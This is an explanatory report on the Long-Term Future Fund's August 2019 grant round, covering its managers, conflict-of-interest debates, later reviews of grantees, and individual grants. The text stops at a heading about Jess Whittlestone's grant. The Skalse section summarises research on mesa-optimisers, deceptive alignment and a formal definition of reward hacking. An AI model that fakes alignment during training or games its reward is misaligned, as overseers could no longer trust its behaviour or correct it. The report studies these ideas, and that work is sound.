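# The Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 grant recommendations

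## The fund, its managers and the thirteen grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and granted them to projects meant to improve the long-run future. It was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how money and time can do the most good. The fund ran from 2017 to 2026 and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it alongside funds for animal welfare, global development and the movement's infrastructure. In 2019 EA Funds was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement's groups, conferences and online forum.

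In August 2019 the fund made thirteen grants worth a little over $400,000, slightly more than 1% of everything it ever gave away. The round is very well documented for its size because the fund's managers published their reasons on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Some of their explanations run to several pages and include the writer's doubts.

### The committee and how it decided

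Until 2018 the fund had a single manager. In July 2018 it divided about $917,000 among four established organisations. More than half went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the theoretical problems of keeping advanced AI under control. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) then handed the fund to a committee. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* argued that several people could put more work into each grant, publish fuller explanations, and find more applicants through their combined personal networks. The new managers would consider any cause relevant to the long-term future. They expected to favour research on existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential), especially work on making advanced AI safe.

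The first committee had five members: Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur, as chair, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Fallshaw left before the August grants went out, leaving four managers. Wage took over as chair, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019), published on 9 July. He signed none of the August write-ups, in which managers publicly explained individual grants, so his views on those grants are missing from the public record. He had signed four write-ups in the previous round, which the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report covers. The managers worked part-time. Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong, said in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's April forum post (2019) that he was not paid for the work.

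For the August round, the fund accepted open applications for about a month, until 28 June. Each manager then entered a vote and a suggested sum for each applicant in a shared spreadsheet. Habryka described the procedure in the comments on the August announcement by the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), and added that the committee was still trying out alternatives, including having managers allocate budgets instead of casting votes. Any manager could veto any grant. Managers noted personal ties to applicants in the same spreadsheet, and the others decided whether they should withdraw from the vote.

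The managers could only recommend grants. CEA held the money, carried out its own due diligence and could refuse to pay. In the spring it had refused a grant that did not meet the legal requirements for payments to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in their next round, but CEA judged it to be outside the fund's historical scope and refused again, and a private donor paid instead. In August three recommendations were dropped before payment because the applicants found other money or other work. The largest was $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation.

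The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, and the length depended on how much time that person had. Readers therefore mostly get the view of a grant's strongest advocate, and a short write-up may mean only that its writer was busy.

### The grants

The sums in the table come from the forum announcement. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which appears in the table, was a research centre at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It studied existential risk until it closed in 2024.

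| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Write-up by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jess Whittlestone | $75,080 | A year's research at Cambridge on links between short- and long-term AI policy, with training in machine learning | Habryka |
| Samuel Hilton, for HIPE | $60,000 | A staff member for a group that helps British civil servants to have high-impact careers | Toner |
| AI Safety Camp | $41,000 | A research programme for people hoping to enter AI safety | Habryka |
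| Sören Mindermann | $36,982 | A supplement to a doctoral stipend, for work on AI strategy at Oxford and FHI | Habryka |
| Chris Chambers | $36,635 | Release from teaching, to promote a journal format in which journals accept studies before the data exist | Habryka |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $30,000 | Independent AI safety research on self-reference, using category theory and related mathematics | Zhu |
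| David Manheim | $30,000 | Models of how states and companies behave where existential risk is at stake | Habryka |
| Stag Lynn | $23,000 | A year of building technical skills for AI safety | Zhu, with comments by Habryka |
| Lynette Bye | $23,000 | Productivity coaching for effective altruists | Habryka |
| Alexander Siegenfeld | $20,000 | Research on complex systems, meant to clarify concepts in AI safety | Zhu |
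| Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg | $13,500 | Fiction about existential risk and effective altruism | Habryka |
| Roam Research | $10,000 | Note-taking software | Zhu |
| Joar Skalse | $10,000 | Training in machine learning, in preparation for AI safety research | Habryka |

In the forum post, the managers put the total distributed at $439,197, but the thirteen amounts listed there add up to $409,197, which is $30,000 less. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) payout report, on EA Funds' site, gives a total of $415,697, which matches the sum of its items. The two lists differ only in Dixon-Luinenburg's grant, which is $13,500 on the forum and $20,000 in the payout report. This accounts for the $6,500 gap between the two sums.

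She received another $20,000 in the next round, which Habryka (2019) described in November as a continuation of the August grant. EA Funds therefore lists $20,000 for her in both rounds. The August grant may have been raised to that amount after the forum post went up, or someone may have copied the later figure into the August list. Neither the managers nor EA Funds explained the difference, or the missing $30,000. The November report also has inconsistent totals, with $466,000 at the top and $471,000 at the foot of the list, while the items add up to $466,000. The calculations below use the forum amounts; using the payout figure would change none of them by much.

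The median grant was $30,000. Ten of the thirteen recipients were individuals, whereas the July 2018 money had all gone to four organisations. Eight grants were for work on AI safety, strategy or policy: Whittlestone, the AI Safety Camp, Mindermann, Gietelink Oldenziel, Manheim, Lynn, Siegenfeld and Skalse. They total $266,062, about 65% of the money. The other five grants, totalling $143,135, funded varied projects, including careers advice in Whitehall and a novel.

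The April round was about twice as large, at $875,150 for 21 grantees, partly because an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived while the managers were choosing. It included unrestricted grants to three organisations, including MIRI. Unlike the August round, it also funded forecasting projects: $70,000 to expand Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, another $70,000 for forecasting infrastructure, and $27,000 to give researchers on existential risk access to skilled forecasters.

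### Choosing from what arrived

The grants were varied partly because the fund's grantmaking was reactive. Habryka explained that he could mostly only choose among the people who had applied. He could not commission work, and he had little time to shape applicants' plans. He wrote that for almost every grant he could think of other projects he would rather have funded, had anyone proposed them. He often backed a project because it was one of very few in a category he thought important and it passed what he called "a moderate bar for quality".

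His example from August was Dixon-Luinenburg, the only applicant who proposed to use fiction to explain ideas about existential risk. He liked her plans and her earlier work, and the lack of competitors also counted in her favour. An earlier example was an AI safety meeting in Montreal, which he supported in 2018 because he thought it would create a lot of value even if the organiser ran it only moderately well.

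Habryka warned that the criticisms in his write-ups, taken together, would give a worse impression of the round than he actually had. He still thought the grants were a much better use of money than the usual alternatives, such as giving to the largest organisations in the field. He also didn't want to publish a list of projects he would like to see, because applicants might then tailor their plans to his taste. He thought the existing balance between his enthusiasms and theirs was "pretty decent".

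Some of the AI safety grantees came to the fund through Zhu, who had spent a lot of time getting to know people interested in the subject. The pool of applicants therefore depended partly on whom the managers knew, much as CEA had intended when it set up the committee.

Habryka wrote eight of the thirteen explanations, with drafting help from his LessWrong colleague Ben Pace. Three of the eight covered the grants to Chambers, Whittlestone and Bye, which other managers had favored more strongly than he did. He wrote that if he alone had been the committee, "we might have not actually made them". He explained these grants because he had more time than the other managers, and cautioned that these write-ups were probably less representative of the fund's real reasons than his others. The three grants total $134,715, about a third of the money. Habryka's account of them is detailed, but the public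 has very little from the managers who favored them more.

Habryka guessed, "very roughly", that the August round was about 25% less cost-effective than April's. In the comments, a reader asked how the best application the fund had rejected compared with those it funded. A fund manager replied that three grants the fund had not ended up making looked more valuable than many it had made. These may be the three grants that were recommended but never paid. Excluding those three, the manager expected the next grant in line to be at least 90% as cost-effective as the round's marginal grant, the one that only just qualified, but only about 60% as cost-effective as the average grant.

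The two percentages fit together if a few strong grants pulled the average well above the bar. Someone judging what the fund had already done would look at the average, while a donor deciding whether to give more would care about the next grant in line. Combined, the two estimates imply that an extra dollar in August would have bought about 45% of what the average dollar bought in April. But nobody showed a calculation for either number, so both are probably best read as statements of how the managers felt about the round.

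### What became of the fund

EA Funds separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2020 and rejoined it five years later. CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gave 1 July 2025 as the target date. The leaders of both organisations hoped that CEA's larger operations staff would make EA Funds more stable, since it moved eight-figure sums each year with only two full-time employees. They also promised to consider renaming any fund whose staff or methods changed sharply, and thought this was most likely to happen to the LTFF.

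In August 2026 the managers closed the fund instead. Caleb Parikh, its last lead, explained why in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When the fund started, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several funders ran large programmes in the field, and the managers had other projects they thought more useful than evaluating small applications. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep views of a field, because it leaves grantmakers little contact with the actual work.

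There was also friction with CEA. Most grants caused no trouble, but some of those Parikh liked best, such as grants to individuals, to companies or to work close to policy advocacy, took disproportionate time and carried legal or reputational risk for CEA. He had therefore begun to rule out some grants in advance. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work within it. Payments to individuals had made up most of the August 2019 round.

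About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept roughly $2.8 million to distribute to existing applicants and through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had recently started, where evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Its organisers expected to pay out between $15 million and $25 million in the first round. The other $0.9 million or so went as a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund within EA Funds led full-time by Lowe Lundin. It takes applications at any time, expects most of its grants to stay below $150,000, and plans to publish quarterly reports describing a representative selection of grants.

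Lundin's team did not take over the LTFF name. Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

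## Grants based on personal acquaintance and references

For five of the thirteen grants, the managers relied mainly on what they knew of the applicant, supported by a positive reference from someone else. These grants went to Stag Lynn, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Alexander Siegenfeld, Sören Mindermann and the company that makes Roam Research. They totaled $119,982, or 29% of the round. Habryka wrote up Mindermann's grant, and Zhu wrote up the other four. Anyone could try Roam's product, but the write-ups for the four individuals cite no research by the applicant that a reader could look up.

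### The five grants

Lynn wanted a year to improve his technical skills, including programming, theoretical neuroscience and game theory, so he could later contribute to AI safety. He had not settled on any projects. He might try to introduce certificates of impact, which are tradable claims to the credit for a project's good effects, or he might work unpaid as an assistant to someone busy and productive in effective altruism. Zhu thought Lynn would do more good this way than by finishing his undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job.

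When the Long-Term Future Fund made the grant, Lynn was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him, which he did for about six weeks in all. Zhu disclosed this in the fund's announcement and, to compensate, added a second opinion from Habryka, who also knew Lynn and thought well of him.

Habryka put a lot of weight on Lynn's results in mathematical olympiads, which included a gold medal in Latvia in 2015. He considered such results one of the best available predictors of whether someone will make progress on the core problems of AI safety. He gave no data for this in the write-up, and skill at contest problems, which somebody has already solved, may not carry over to a field where people still disagree about what the problems are. Habryka also credited Lynn with improving two summer programmes for talented school pupils by helping to find strong participants and suggesting changes to the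 curriculum. This seems like better evidence because other people had seen and used the work, but it concerns running summer programmes rather than doing AI safety research.

Gietelink Oldenziel proposed to study self-reference using category theory and related areas of abstract mathematics. Self-reference matters to MIRI because an AI able to improve itself would have to reason about itself. Zhu had talked with him in some depth and liked his research taste and clarity of thought. MIRI had also offered Gietelink Oldenziel an internship, which is probably stronger evidence than a letter of recommendation because an organisation has to spend its researchers' time on an intern. The grant was to pay for about a year and a half of research after the internship, during which he would report to MIRI's researchers and get their feedback.

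Gietelink Oldenziel stayed in the field. Timaeus, an AI safety research group whose founders began planning it in June 2023, introduced him as its team member for strategy and outreach and as a doctoral student at University College London. The group works on developmental interpretability, which the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, describes as building tools to detect and interpret structural shifts in a model during training. His LessWrong page lists posts up to April 2025, including an announcement of a meeting on agent foundations, which attempts to give concepts such as agency and decision-making a mathematical basis and is close to what he proposed in 2019.

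All this fits Zhu's bet on the person somewhat better than his bet on the topic, since the grantee's stated role at Timaeus was organisational. The grant's counterfactual value is still unclear, because MIRI already wanted him as an intern and he might well have stayed in AI safety without the $30,000. His case doesn't show how the other four grants turned out, so their results also need to be compared with what the managers hoped for.

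Siegenfeld, a fifth-year graduate student in physics at MIT, wanted to do deconfusion research, which tries to make unclear concepts precise enough to reason about before anyone tries to solve problems stated in terms of them. He planned to study how to describe a complex system at several scales at once, building on the work of his adviser, Yaneer Bar-Yam. Zhu had been friends with him since they were undergraduates at MIT and rated his technical ability highly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI, had also recommended him to the fund. After the fund had paid the grant, Siegenfeld would publish a paper, and MIRI researchers would evaluate it to help him decide whether and how to continue.

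Roam Research makes a note-taking web application that automates the Zettelkasten method, a way of drafting documents from linked index cards. The $10,000 went towards general running costs, including the expenses of its chief executive, Conor White-Sullivan, one employee and several contractors. White-Sullivan and Zhu were friends and had shared a house for a few months.

Zhu at first doubted that Roam would ever have active users, but changed his mind after a call with White-Sullivan about the application. His year of doubt is some evidence that he was not simply trying to help a friend. He also cited a MIRI researcher who said the method had doubled his research productivity, and a favourable review by the writer Sarah Constantin. By the time the write-up appeared, Zhu was using Roam himself and recommending it to friends, but he had switched after the decision, so his own use cannot have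 been a reason for it. The users he had in mind were people much like himself, who already treated note-taking software as part of how they think.

Mindermann's grant was different because Habryka mostly deferred to other people's judgement. Mindermann was about to start a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford, with Allan Dafoe of FHI as co-supervisor so that he could work on AI strategy. His stipend was £15,000 a year, and he hoped to roughly double it. He explained in his application that he was losing time and energy to comparing prices, slow travel, cheap food and waiting for health care. The fund gave him about $18,500 a year for two years, close to the annual amount he had requested.

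Habryka knew him from his own time at CEA, and thought well of his general competence and his basic thinking about AI alignment. Habryka wrote that he was "not currently very excited" about the work of Dafoe's team, but he supported the grant because he trusted Nick Bostrom and several other researchers at FHI, and because he believed Oxford's budget rules kept FHI from topping up stipends itself. He thought the fund should usually help when an institute like FHI has a logistical problem. This reasoning is sensible if FHI chose its students well, but Habryka did not offer a separate test of that.

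The outside opinions came from a small circle. MIRI staff supplied one each for Gietelink Oldenziel, Siegenfeld and Roam, and were also going to assess the two researchers' later work. MIRI had received money from the fund in April. Three favourable opinions from one organisation are weaker evidence than three from people who disagree about what matters in AI safety. That doesn't make the opinions wrong, and few people could have judged this kind of research in 2019. But if MIRI's research agenda was a mistake, the grants to Gietelink Oldenziel and Siegenfeld were probably mistakes too, and MIRI's researchers were not well placed to notice.

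### How the fund handled personal ties in 2019

The fund had no written conflict-of-interest rules of its own when it made these grants. The managers decided case by case whether a tie meant that one of them should withdraw from the vote. When a reader asked about this under the fund's announcement, Habryka replied that the group had so far always agreed with each manager's own view of whether to withdraw.

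He also described how the managers usually handled each kind of tie. A manager who had worked with an applicant or was an old friend could still vote, but the write-up mentioned the tie. If a manager lived with an applicant, the others were hesitant to rely on that manager's word and looked for other opinions. A past or current romantic relationship would have led to recusal, though he did not think this had ever come up. The managers published a manager's tie if that manager's vote had affected the decision. Zhu's three disclosures therefore suggest that his vote affected the decisions on Lynn, Siegenfeld and Roam.

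Another commenter, Max Daniel, wrote that he had some tentative concerns after reading the recommendations and that the answer had helped. It mattered to how much he trusted the fund's decisions and how willing he was to donate, and he would have liked to see it in the announcement. Habryka said that he had felt odd giving prominence to such an informal procedure, and that he expected to have a firmer policy by the next round. Daniel's point seems right, because any donor would find a list of disclosed ties hard to interpret without knowing what the managers do about them.

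### The draft policy of February 2020

The firmer policy took somewhat longer. Habryka (2020), in *Request for Feedback*, published a draft on 5 February, which he had written with some CEA staff and the other managers. It was a supplement to a CEA policy, also still in draft, that barred managers from proposing grants to their own organisations or taking part in decisions about them. The supplement dealt with personal ties:

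| Tie between manager and applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended within the past year | Recusal |
| Close family | Recusal |
| Substantial romantic relationship that ended more than a year ago | Public disclosure if the manager votes and the fund makes the grant |
| Shared home | Public disclosure if the manager votes and the fund makes the grant |
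| Close friend or partner of the manager works for the applicant or depends on the applicant for money | Public disclosure if the manager votes and the fund makes the grant |
| Close friendship (about four hours a month together) or a significant joint project | Disclosure |
| Ordinary friendship without a shared home | Nothing |

Under these rules, Zhu could have voted on all three grants where he had disclosed a tie. He would have had to publish his living arrangement with Lynn, but his friendships with Siegenfeld and White-Sullivan only if they were close. His disclosures in August therefore already met or exceeded the draft's requirements. The draft also listed circumstances that should make a manager more inclined to disclose, such as a large power imbalance where the applicant is short of money or early in their career. Lynn, who was early in his career and living in a manager's home,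 seems a fairly clear example.

Several readers thought the draft was too lax. Will Bradshaw wanted managers to recuse themselves over close friendships and active collaborations, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Ozzie Gooen suggested separating the person who deals with an applicant from the people who decide, as employers often do when an employee recommends a candidate. This would also spare applicants the awkwardness of being judged by their friends. The commenter Larks argued that a conflicted manager should leave the decision entirely and that the others should research the application themselves, which would also reduce any bias towards people already in the community.

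Habryka answered that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project and its people to assess it, and that those managers were also the most likely to have ties to the people involved. The managers could not spend more than about an hour of the whole committee's time on a grant. If the best-informed manager withdrew, the others would either pass up some of the best opportunities or vote on the strength of that manager's word, which would leave less accountability than if the manager had voted openly. Habryka preferred to keep the manager's vote, gather more references and rely on the other managers' vetoes.

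Jonas Vollmer, who later ran EA Funds, pointed out in May 2020 that a recused manager could still pass on information, and that recusal would push the others to investigate more, which Habryka said he wanted. A veto works only if the other managers are paying attention. Habryka replied that in his experience people who withdraw also stop arguing for a grant, and that a loosely connected committee would not learn what they know. He added that in practice a single manager investigated most grants while the rest provided basic oversight.

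That last admission supports the critics at least as much as it supports him. If one person does nearly all the checking, a donor who trusts the committee is trusting that person, and a close friendship with the applicant matters more. The harm from recusal would also have varied between the August grants. It would have been small for Lynn, because Habryka knew him and was in favour, and for Roam, because any manager could have tried the software and telephoned a few users. Habryka's argument is strongest for Siegenfeld, whose research few people could assess, but even there the fund had Benson-Tilsen's recommendation.

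Habryka also compared the fund to Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that had close social ties to many of its grantees and had stopped disclosing most of those ties because of the burden. Larks replied that Open Philanthropy advised a handful of donors who could ask for private details, whereas the LTFF's donors could see only what the fund published. Habryka agreed that the fund should keep disclosing such ties, and said he wanted to copy only the foundation's reluctance to recuse.

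Some commenters on *Request for Feedback* suggested ways to avoid the choice. One proposed that managers tell a third party inside the organisation about every tie. The third party would decide case by case what to do and keep a confidential record, as the Australian public service does. Others suggested an outside board, partly because publishing past relationships might deter applicants. Habryka was wary of boards whose members have little time and no real stake in the outcome.

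Some donors raised concerns about conflicts of interest in a 2020 survey. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 Grants* (2020) says that EA Funds intended to introduce stricter rules on grants to managers' personal acquaintances. A later internal policy, which Vollmer shared in a beta version, made recusal the default for close friends and people living together. Recused managers could still offer information, and if nobody else could judge an application well, EA Funds preferred an evaluation by a conflicted manager to none. The same policy dropped any requirement to publish ties in the grant reports, which made it harder for donors to check for bias.

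### How earlier grants turned out

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) is the closest thing to a test of whether the managers judged people well, which the arguments about recusal don't settle. It reviews the two rounds before August 2019, in November 2018 and April 2019. By the time of the review, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
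|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less good than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because he thought he had a conflict of interest. For the rest, he briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and judged each grant against its own purpose, mostly without contacting anyone. He kept nearly all the individual verdicts private because a mistaken one could hurt the person concerned.

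One of the two evaluations Sempere published covers Robert Miles, who had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this better than expected, but noted that the videos' value probably depends on whether they lead to new researchers, donors or some wider change, which is hard to measure.

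Of the 17 grants Sempere could judge, six beat expectations, five met them and six fell short, which is roughly what one would hope to see if the managers' expectations were realistic. He put the success rate at 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for a fund that accepts many failures in exchange for a few large successes. Any rate is uncertain because six other grants had very little information. Those six averaged about $48,000, against $30,000 for the rest, so more than a third of the money went to work that an outsider could not easily assess.

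The review is only indirect evidence about the August grants. It did not cover that round, and Sempere did not separate grantees whom a manager knew personally from strangers, which would be the most useful comparison here. At best, it tests the same managers' judgement in general.

Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. By that criterion, Roam, which had a working product, and Siegenfeld, who was already several years into research with Bar-Yam, look like safer choices than Lynn, who was asking for time to find out what he would work on. Sempere had little evidence about grants like Lynn's, since only one in his sample was for building skills.

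He also warned against assuming that silent grantees had failed. He had at first been inclined to assume this, but when he followed up on some of them, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

In the comments on the August announcement, Habryka wrote that he might spend less time on future write-ups and more on finding out how past grants had gone. When Sempere did his review two years later, he was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done something similar.

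## Grants based on the applicant's writing

Habryka could cite publicly available work for four other grants. These went to Joar Skalse, David Manheim, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg and Jess Whittlestone, and totalled $128,580, or 31% of the round. Sempere later found that grantees did better at work they had done before, which counts in favour of most of these four. Habryka's judgement is also easier to check for these grants, because readers can look at the same work and reach their own view.

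### Joar Skalse and mesa-optimisation

Skalse was about to start the last year of a computer science and philosophy degree at Oxford. He planned to go into AI safety research afterwards and wanted to get better at machine learning first. The $10,000 would help pay for computing power, conferences and living in Oxford during the vacations. Habryka supported him mainly because of a paper Skalse had co-written that June.

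*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what might happen if training an AI system produced a system that was itself an optimiser. An optimiser here is a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone doesn't settle whether something is an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

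A learning algorithm trains a neural network by adjusting it until it scores well on an objective the programmers chose. The algorithm is an optimiser, and the trained network is a second one if it compares plans and picks the best by some criterion of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the first the base optimiser and the second a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The mesa-optimiser's objective comes from the base optimiser keeping whatever produced good results during training, so nobody writes it.

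Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. During training, an agent trying to reach a door would earn the same reward as one trying to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might navigate skilfully to the red objects. The researchers call this pseudo-alignment. The inner alignment problem is making the network's objective match the training objective, and the outer alignment problem is making the training objective match what the programmers want. Hubinger and colleagues were especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training objective and scores well on it only as a means to some other goal.

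They also compared training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children. They warned that the analogy would not hold up under close examination, and that researchers understood very little about when mesa-optimisers would appear. So in 2019 the paper mainly offered a set of concepts.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's August announcement, Habryka ranked *Risks from Learned Optimization* as probably the second most important piece of writing on AI alignment of the previous twelve months, after *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. He was still using the paper's terms months later, and it had helped him think about whether a system like the Go program AlphaGo could become dangerous if scaled up. Researchers he respected had also referred to it favourably. He did not know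 how much of the work was Skalse's, but according to the blog version, Skalse and three co-authors contributed equally.

The paper was also one of Habryka's examples of the right amount of formalism. In an addendum to the announcement, he argued that much of technical academia rewards people for using a lot of mathematics to make their writing look impressive, which makes it hard to understand. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who thought that progress in AI safety mostly meant stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. Yudkowsky's example was Stuart Armstrong's early idea for making an AI indifferent to whether someone switches it off. The idea failed, but it taught people something about the problem. Yudkowsky thought that a later journal paper Armstrong co-wrote had lost its caveats and its account of what remained unsolved so that it could be published.

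Skalse's later career is a test of this view, because he went into academia and proved theorems. His King's College London staff profile, *Joar Skalse*, lists an Oxford doctorate in 2025, membership of FHI during the doctorate, a start-up he co-founded, and his current post as a researcher in technical AI safety.

Three years after the grant, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which a system trained on an imperfect proxy for the true goal does badly on that goal. In the definition, J₁(π) is the expected proxy reward from following a policy π (a way of behaving), and J₂(π) is the expected true reward. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Switching from π to π′ then increases the expected proxy reward but reduces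 the expected true reward.

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. If the robot raises its score by choosing different rooms, the owner is never worse off. But if the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

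The main theorem shows that unhackable pairs are much more limited than this example suggests if the system may adopt any policy at all, including ones that act partly at random. A pair is then unhackable only when both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The two rewards put different weights on the same frequencies, so unless the weights point in the same direction, some change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. Useful exceptions always exist when the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight combinations of rooms.

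Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other, so the theorem doesn't show how often hacking will happen in practice. Other researchers have still found the definition useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it "canonical" and builds a proof on it, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites the paper when explaining what reward hacking is.

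ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists eleven publications by Skalse. He explains in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that most of his doctoral research aimed to develop a theoretical foundation for reward learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from data such as their behaviour. He has repeatedly studied how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before a system that relies on it infers the wrong goals.

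This seems close to the conceptual work Habryka hoped to encourage, though more mathematical than he generally liked. The mathematics was justified for reward hacking, since informal discussion would probably not have shown how rare safe proxies are. The grant contributed only a little, because Skalse had already chosen the field and had asked for money to do productive research "sooner than otherwise".

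### David Manheim and information cascades

Manheim asked for money to spend two to three months modelling how states and companies might behave as AI systems become more powerful. He would build on similar work on biological weapons that he had done for FHI's biosecurity group and for planning at Open Philanthropy.

Habryka was not excited about the project. He expected research on international relations to be worse than most science, because political influence distorts it and its researchers can run few experiments. He admitted that he had read little of it.

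Habryka's other worry was about biosecurity, where people often keep their reasons secret to avoid spreading dangerous ideas. He feared that this could cause an information cascade, in which people share their beliefs without their reasons and treat each other's confidence as evidence. A whole group can then end up agreeing with little evidence for their view. He thought biosecurity work was valuable, but mostly because of private conversations that he found hard to summarise. The specialists he had asked were usually reluctant to explain what had convinced them, so he did not feel able to defer to them.

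He trusted Manheim because Manheim argued in public, in posts and comments on LessWrong and elsewhere. Manheim also had a doctorate from the RAND Corporation's graduate programme in public policy and was a "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events. He had turned a terse post by Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, into a joint paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it. Skalse and colleagues later cited that paper for its list of four ways this can happen.

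Habryka told Manheim he could work on whatever he thought best. Habryka probably would not have recommended the grant without Manheim's public record, and would hesitate to fund him again if Manheim stopped taking part in public discussion. Requiring public work is a sensible safeguard against a cascade because it lets strangers find mistakes. The safeguard is weaker for the biosecurity research Manheim meant to build on, because his openness about Goodhart's law does not let anyone check conclusions that rest on confidential material.

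MIRI was also connected to two of these grants. It supported the research on mesa-optimisation, and Garrabrant co-wrote both the resulting paper and the one on Goodhart's law. But people who disagreed with MIRI could criticise these papers, unlike the private references behind the grants to Siegenfeld and Gietelink Oldenziel.

### Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg and the case for fiction

Dixon-Luinenburg wanted three months to find out whether she could write an original novel about existential risk and related themes. She expected a complete book to take about a year and hoped to finish an outline and several chapters in the three months. Over the previous two years she had written 1.2 million words of fan fiction with effective altruist themes, mostly while working full-time.

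Habryka expected the grant to surprise people, so he split the argument into three questions: whether such fiction is valuable, whether she could write it, and whether money would change the result.

For the first, he relied on examples of influential fiction. He thought that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry, had probably recruited more productive alignment researchers than anything else. Ayn Rand's novels had helped neoliberalism spread, and people often name Francis Bacon's *The New Atlantis* as the main inspiration for the Royal Society. Nations and religions also rest on shared stories. Except in the Harry Potter case, he claimed only that the effects were large, not that they were good.

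He thought stories were especially useful for showing habits of thought in action, giving people a shared vocabulary and making distant goals feel concrete. They are less useful for weighing data, defining technical terms and answering other researchers. Nearly all writing about existential risk was non-fiction, so he wanted to try fiction.

The commenter Ben West agreed that some fiction had changed the world but guessed that most of it had "approximately zero impact". He asked what would count as success and suggested a place on a military reading list, where *Ender's Game* often appears, or on a reading list by someone like Bill Gates. He also wondered why *Crystal Society*, a novel that deals with AI alignment much more directly than the Harry Potter story, had done so much less for recruitment.

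West's objection is a good one. Every example Habryka gave was a success, and a funder cannot judge from successes alone how likely the next novel is to succeed. Habryka liked the reading-list test and agreed that he could define success better. He promised a fuller answer, and when West reminded him, he said it would probably take another two weeks, but he did not give one in that discussion. Another reader suggested that recruitment books work best on people one or two steps away from the field, such as quantitatively minded readers who enjoy arguments about rationality. This might explain the difference West had noticed, though nobody tested it.

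On the second question, Habryka cited readers whose taste he trusted, some of whom said the fan fiction had improved their handling of crises or their thinking about ethics. He also praised Dixon-Luinenburg's blog and her record of organising events. The organising suggests that she would finish what she started, but it is little evidence of whether strangers would want to read the book. Her ten or so regular test readers were all effective altruists, so their reactions could not show that either. Habryka himself mainly worried that she might lose motivation, or that the novel might be enjoyable without helping anyone understand the issues.

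The third question was hard to answer because she had already written so much without a grant. Habryka argued partly on principle that funders should not refuse to pay people just because they would do valuable work for free, and that paying her might encourage others. He also expected that working full-time would improve the parts she found less stimulating, such as editing and restructuring. Only this last point directly concerns how much the money would change her own book, and it seems plausible given that her drafts ran to more than a million words.

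Because the grant was limited to three months, a mistake would have cost little. At the end, she sent the managers drafts, and they found them promising enough to fund her again. In the Long-Term Future Fund's November report, Habryka wrote that she should probably look for other funders afterwards, partly so that someone outside the fund would assess the project.

### Jess Whittlestone and the two camps in AI policy

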